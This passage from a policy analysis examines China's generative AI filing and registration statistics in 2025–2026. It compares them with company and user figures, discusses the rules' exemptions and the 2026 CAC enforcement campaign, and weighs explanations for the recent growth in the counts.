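The timing in 2025 is consistent with this. Qian reports a jump in deployments about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January, and another in new models after about six months. The official figures show a similar pattern. Registrations rose from 18 a month in the first quarter to 25 in the second, then fell to 19 in July and August. Over the same periods, filings rose from 15 a month to 31 and then 50. Since reviews take a few months, this could reflect a rush to use DeepSeek followed by a rush to compete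 with it, though three periods are limited evidence.

Filings have sped up, so the totals don't show the other half of Schaefer's prediction, a slowdown in core models. Qian found that leading developers filed fewer new models in 2025, but attributes this to consolidation and to their work on updates, which the lists don't record. The overall rise could still fit Schaefer's prediction if most new filings are fine-tuned models for particular industries. In Beijing's January breakdown, 80 of the 201 were industry-specific, but there is no earlier breakdown to compare it with.

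A registration is not the same as a sector application either, because whether a product is registered or filed doesn't depend on what it is for. A general chatbot that runs on DeepSeek is a registration, and a medical model that a hospital supplier fine-tuned itself may be a filing. Registrations can also rise because more companies comply. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the first stage of a CAC campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 products, which would give the owners of unregistered apps a good reason to register.

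Comparing the compilations doesn't settle the question either, because the two teams probably drew the line between technical support and direct services in different places. Pi and colleagues class about 1,160 algorithms as technical support in November 2025, hardly more than the 1,104 entries for business customers that Schaefer counted seven months earlier. If the categories matched, almost all of the 1,800 or so algorithms added in between would have served end users directly, which is too abrupt a turn to applications to be believable.

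To test the prediction, someone would have to sort every entry since April 2025 into Schaefer's 25 categories and re-sort the older entries with the same model, so that a change of classifier isn't mistaken for a change in the market. They would also have to report filings and registrations separately. If the general-purpose and multimedia share fell in both, Schaefer would be right about the shift.

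Whether companies have become more willing to depend on a rival's model is a separate question, and the evidence may already be public. In its latest notice, the CAC (国家网信办) tells operators of live AI applications to display the name and number of the filed or registered service their applications use. Researchers could collect these labels to count how many products run on DeepSeek or Qwen, and how many use a model from their own corporate group.

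## Checking the counts against the market, the exemptions and enforcement

### New companies and users

In the first half of 2026, founders in China set up 55,000 companies in generative AI, 28% more than a year earlier. Over the same six months, providers completed 240 filings and 163 registrations, about one for every 136 new companies. Lin (2026) reported the national market regulator's figure of 55,000 for People's Daily in *上半年生成式人工智能领域新设企业增长28.0%*.

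This doesn't mean that more than 99% of the new companies are breaking the rules. Lin's article doesn't define "generative AI company", and another figure in it suggests that the regulator's categories are very loose. The article counts 116,000 new companies in humanoid robots, but a September 2026 report from CNNIC, which runs China's official surveys of internet use, counts just over 400 humanoid robot models in the same half-year. Most of those 116,000 companies can't be building humanoid robots. They are probably suppliers, dealers and businesses that mentioned the field in their registration papers, and the same is likely true of many of the 55,000. Others won't have a product yet or will only use AI in-house.

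User numbers are easier to interpret. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) puts generative AI users at 602 million in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. Xinhua reported a CNNIC estimate of more than 700 million users by mid-2026, over half the population.

The number of filed services may not be a good gauge of use. In 2025, the number of users and the number of filed services both grew to about two and a half times their earlier size, but in the first half of 2026, users increased by about a sixth and filed services by nearly a third.

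Dividing users by filed services gives roughly 700,000 people per service, but almost no real product is close to that average. Providers file before they launch, and a service stays on the list even if nobody ever downloads it. The most common use also doesn't require many products. In CNNIC's September report, 76% of users say they ask AI questions, which any general chatbot can answer, while 32.5% use it for work summaries, minutes or slides.

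At the other extreme, the CAC announced seven phone services in July 2026. Merits & Tree lists them as the AI systems of Apple, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi and Samsung, plus a Nubia phone built around ByteDance's Doubao model. Those brands make most of the phones sold in China, where 1.12 billion people go online by phone. The seven services could therefore end up serving several hundred million people, although only newer phones can run such models for now. Each counts as one entry, the same as a start-up's homework helper with forty users.

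### What the rules leave out

Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. No filing is needed for an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff, a model that a laboratory trains for an experiment, or a photo app that a Shenzhen company offers only in Brazil. If the bank opens its assistant to customers, it loses the exemption and has to determine whether the service meets the public-opinion threshold.

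In-house use is probably the biggest gap in the counts. According to CNNIC's September report, more than 30% of manufacturers above the official size threshold use AI, for work ranging from product design to quality inspection. Hardly any of this use has to appear on a CAC list. The 30% covers every kind of AI, including cameras that spot faulty parts, so it doesn't show how much generative AI the lists miss.

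The measures also apply to foreign companies that serve the mainland public, and Article 20 lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked if it doesn't comply. Someone on the mainland who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN may well be one of CNNIC's 700 million users, but ChatGPT is not among the 1,245 services.

The measures don't mention downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, so on a plain reading, a developer who only posts weights for download is not a provider. The duty to file would begin when someone builds a public service on those weights, though officials could read the definition more broadly. This makes little difference for the best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they also run chatbots and have filed those.

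In the Beijing CAC's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), registration is for applications that directly call a filed model "through an API or other means". The "other means" could include downloading Alibaba's Qwen and running an unmodified copy on one's own servers. A company that fine-tunes its copy probably has to file, as the developers of Beijing's 109 fine-tuned models did. A person who runs the model at home for private use doesn't have to register or file. Merits & Tree reports that developers had downloaded MiniCPM, a Chinese family of small models, more than 38 million times by July 2026. Many of those downloads were presumably abroad or for testing, but even those used in working products in China may not appear on the lists.

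### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. In a statement on the first phase, published on 6 July, it named four main problems: failure to file or register, weak safety and moderation systems, AI data poisoning, and missing labels on AI-generated content. By then, officials had "handled" more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, acted against 26,000 accounts, and removed over 1,300 AI-related goods from sale, along with nine open-source data sets.

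At the end of June, the official totals stood at 988 filings and 598 registrations, or 1,586 together. The campaign dealt with almost nine products for every one on the lists. This ratio doesn't show how many products were unfiled, because the CAC doesn't break the 14,000 down by violation. A chatbot with a valid filing could be among them because it failed to label its pictures. The units differ too. An agent that a user built on a big platform might count as one of the 14,000, while the lists might contain only the platform.

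Still, the number of unfiled products could be large compared with the number on the lists. If one in ten of the 14,000 products were unfiled, that would be 1,400, nearly as many as had completed either procedure by then.

The statement doesn't name any company that the CAC punished for failing to file or register. It says Beijing's office took down a batch of offending apps and accounts, but not what each had done wrong. It also doesn't define "handled", which could mean anything from an order to fix a label to removal.

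The penalties are mild on paper. Under the 2022 provisions, a company that fails to file an algorithm gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Some cities pay companies 500,000 yuan or more for completing a filing, at least five times the maximum fine.

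Losing access to customers is a much bigger threat. According to the CAC, Huawei's app store now checks generative AI filings and content labels when it reviews apps. This is better evidence that stores enforce the filing rules than the 2023 removals of ChatGPT apps are. Services that run only as websites don't face this check, though.

### Apple's filing and the new categories

Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, came out in the United States in October 2024. A local subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), completed the first Chinese filing for it on 8 July 2026, according to *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026), an article from the Chinese gadget news site Kuai Keji. That filing covered only phones.

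On 4 November, Apple opened some of the features to developers in China through a test version of iOS 27.3. Phoenix Tech's *苹果平板、笔记本电脑可以使用“Apple智能”了* (2026) lists live translation, writing tools and a tool for erasing objects from photos among them. Five days later, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that Apple had completed filing for tablets and laptops as well. Phoenix Tech's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Apple planned to release the features to the Chinese public in December.

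Apple had already filed a service called Apple Intelligence, but it went through a further step to extend it to an iPad. For a foreign company in China, filing can therefore determine which devices get a feature as well as whether the feature launches at all.

Apple filed instead of registering an application that calls a filed model. Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support, which would explain why it filed. Alibaba's Qwen model is also built into Siri and the writing tools, and Siri can pass some requests to it. If Apple used only Qwen, it could perhaps have registered instead.

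It is less clear how much of the delay was due to the CAC. Apple needed a Chinese partner and a model for the Chinese market before it had anything to file. After the July filing, Apple took almost four more months to release a test version, and the phone filing can't have caused that part of the delay.

In its notices, the CAC now singles out two kinds of service within the generative AI total. One is AI that runs on the phone itself, with seven services in July and three more in Yicai's published figures for September and October.

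The other is human-like interaction, which includes AI companions. One service of this kind was filed in September and October. It is probably the first under that label, since the rules on such services took effect only on 15 July, but the CAC doesn't call it the first. Companies may well have filed companion chatbots earlier as ordinary generative AI services. The new rules forbid providers from designing a service to replace a user's social life or make the user dependent on it, according to Merits & Tree. They also require an easy way to leave and, in most cases, the user's consent before a company shares conversations with third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

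### Why the counts grew faster in 2026

Comparing the same months of 2025 and 2026 splits the rise into two quite different parts.

| Period | Filings, 2025 | Filings, 2026 | Registrations, 2025 | Registrations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 137 | 240 | 128 | 163 |
| July–October | 172 | 257 | 73 | 357 |

Filings were 75% higher than a year earlier in the first half and 49% higher from July to October. Registrations were up by only 27% in the first half, then rose to nearly five times the level of a year earlier. The two increases may therefore have different explanations.

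**New categories** explain very little of the rise. Phone services and AI companions made up 11 of the 257 new filings from July to October, or about 4%.

The evidence for **faster review** is better, but it comes only from Beijing. In February 2026 the city reported that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Shortening the wait clears a backlog once. At the national pace of early 2026, 30 services a month, a wait two months shorter would let about 60 services finish early. The monthly number would then return to 30 unless more companies applied. From May to October, providers completed nearly 200 more filings than they would have at the earlier pace. Even if every province had matched Beijing's improvement, faster review would account for less than a third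 of those extra filings.

Beijing's numbers don't support this explanation either. The city had 27% of all filed services in early January but only about 21% of those added between then and August. If its faster review had driven the national increase, its share should have risen. Other provinces may have sped up their reviews even more, but that claim would need evidence.

**More products** is a good explanation for the growth in filings. CNNIC's September report counts 1,255 AI funding deals in the first half of 2026, already 78% of the number for all of 2025. This pace is 56% above the previous year's, close to the growth in filings. The match is rough, since the deals include companies that will never file a chatbot, and a company that raised money in May may not have a product until next year. The 28% growth in new companies also supports this explanation. For registrations, the explanation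 holds only until June, because nothing in the market figures suggests that the number of AI apps quintupled over the summer.

**Wider local registration** could mean that more provinces had begun to register applications in earnest. That should spread registrations out, but they have spread little, if at all. Beijing had 352 by 19 November and Shanghai at least 229, together about 60% of the national total of 955. The dates differ by a few weeks, so the true share may be a little lower. These two offices may also be processing more applications, or accepting kinds of product they previously didn't register. More than half of the registrations Beijing has added since early January came in a single notice of 106, which doesn't look like steady demand.

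Stricter enforcement fits the timing of the registrations best. The campaign that began in April gave the owners of unregistered apps a reason to register, and registrations rose in each of the next three two-month periods, from 68 to 133 to 224. Apps must also display a launch number, which makes unregistered ones easier to spot.

The jump in registrations may not be entirely due to enforcement, the obvious explanation, because registrations also surged at the end of 2025, months before the campaign, and that surge was over by January. Checking how many of the newly registered apps were already in app stores before April would give much stronger evidence. Most of them would have been there if enforcement caused the jump, whereas most would be newer if it came from a boom in new products.

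No deadline for existing products to file or register appears in the campaign statement, Beijing's registration notice or the CAC's latest national figures. A deadline in 2026 would also produce a rush followed by a drop, but it can't be used to explain the rise without an official text that sets one.
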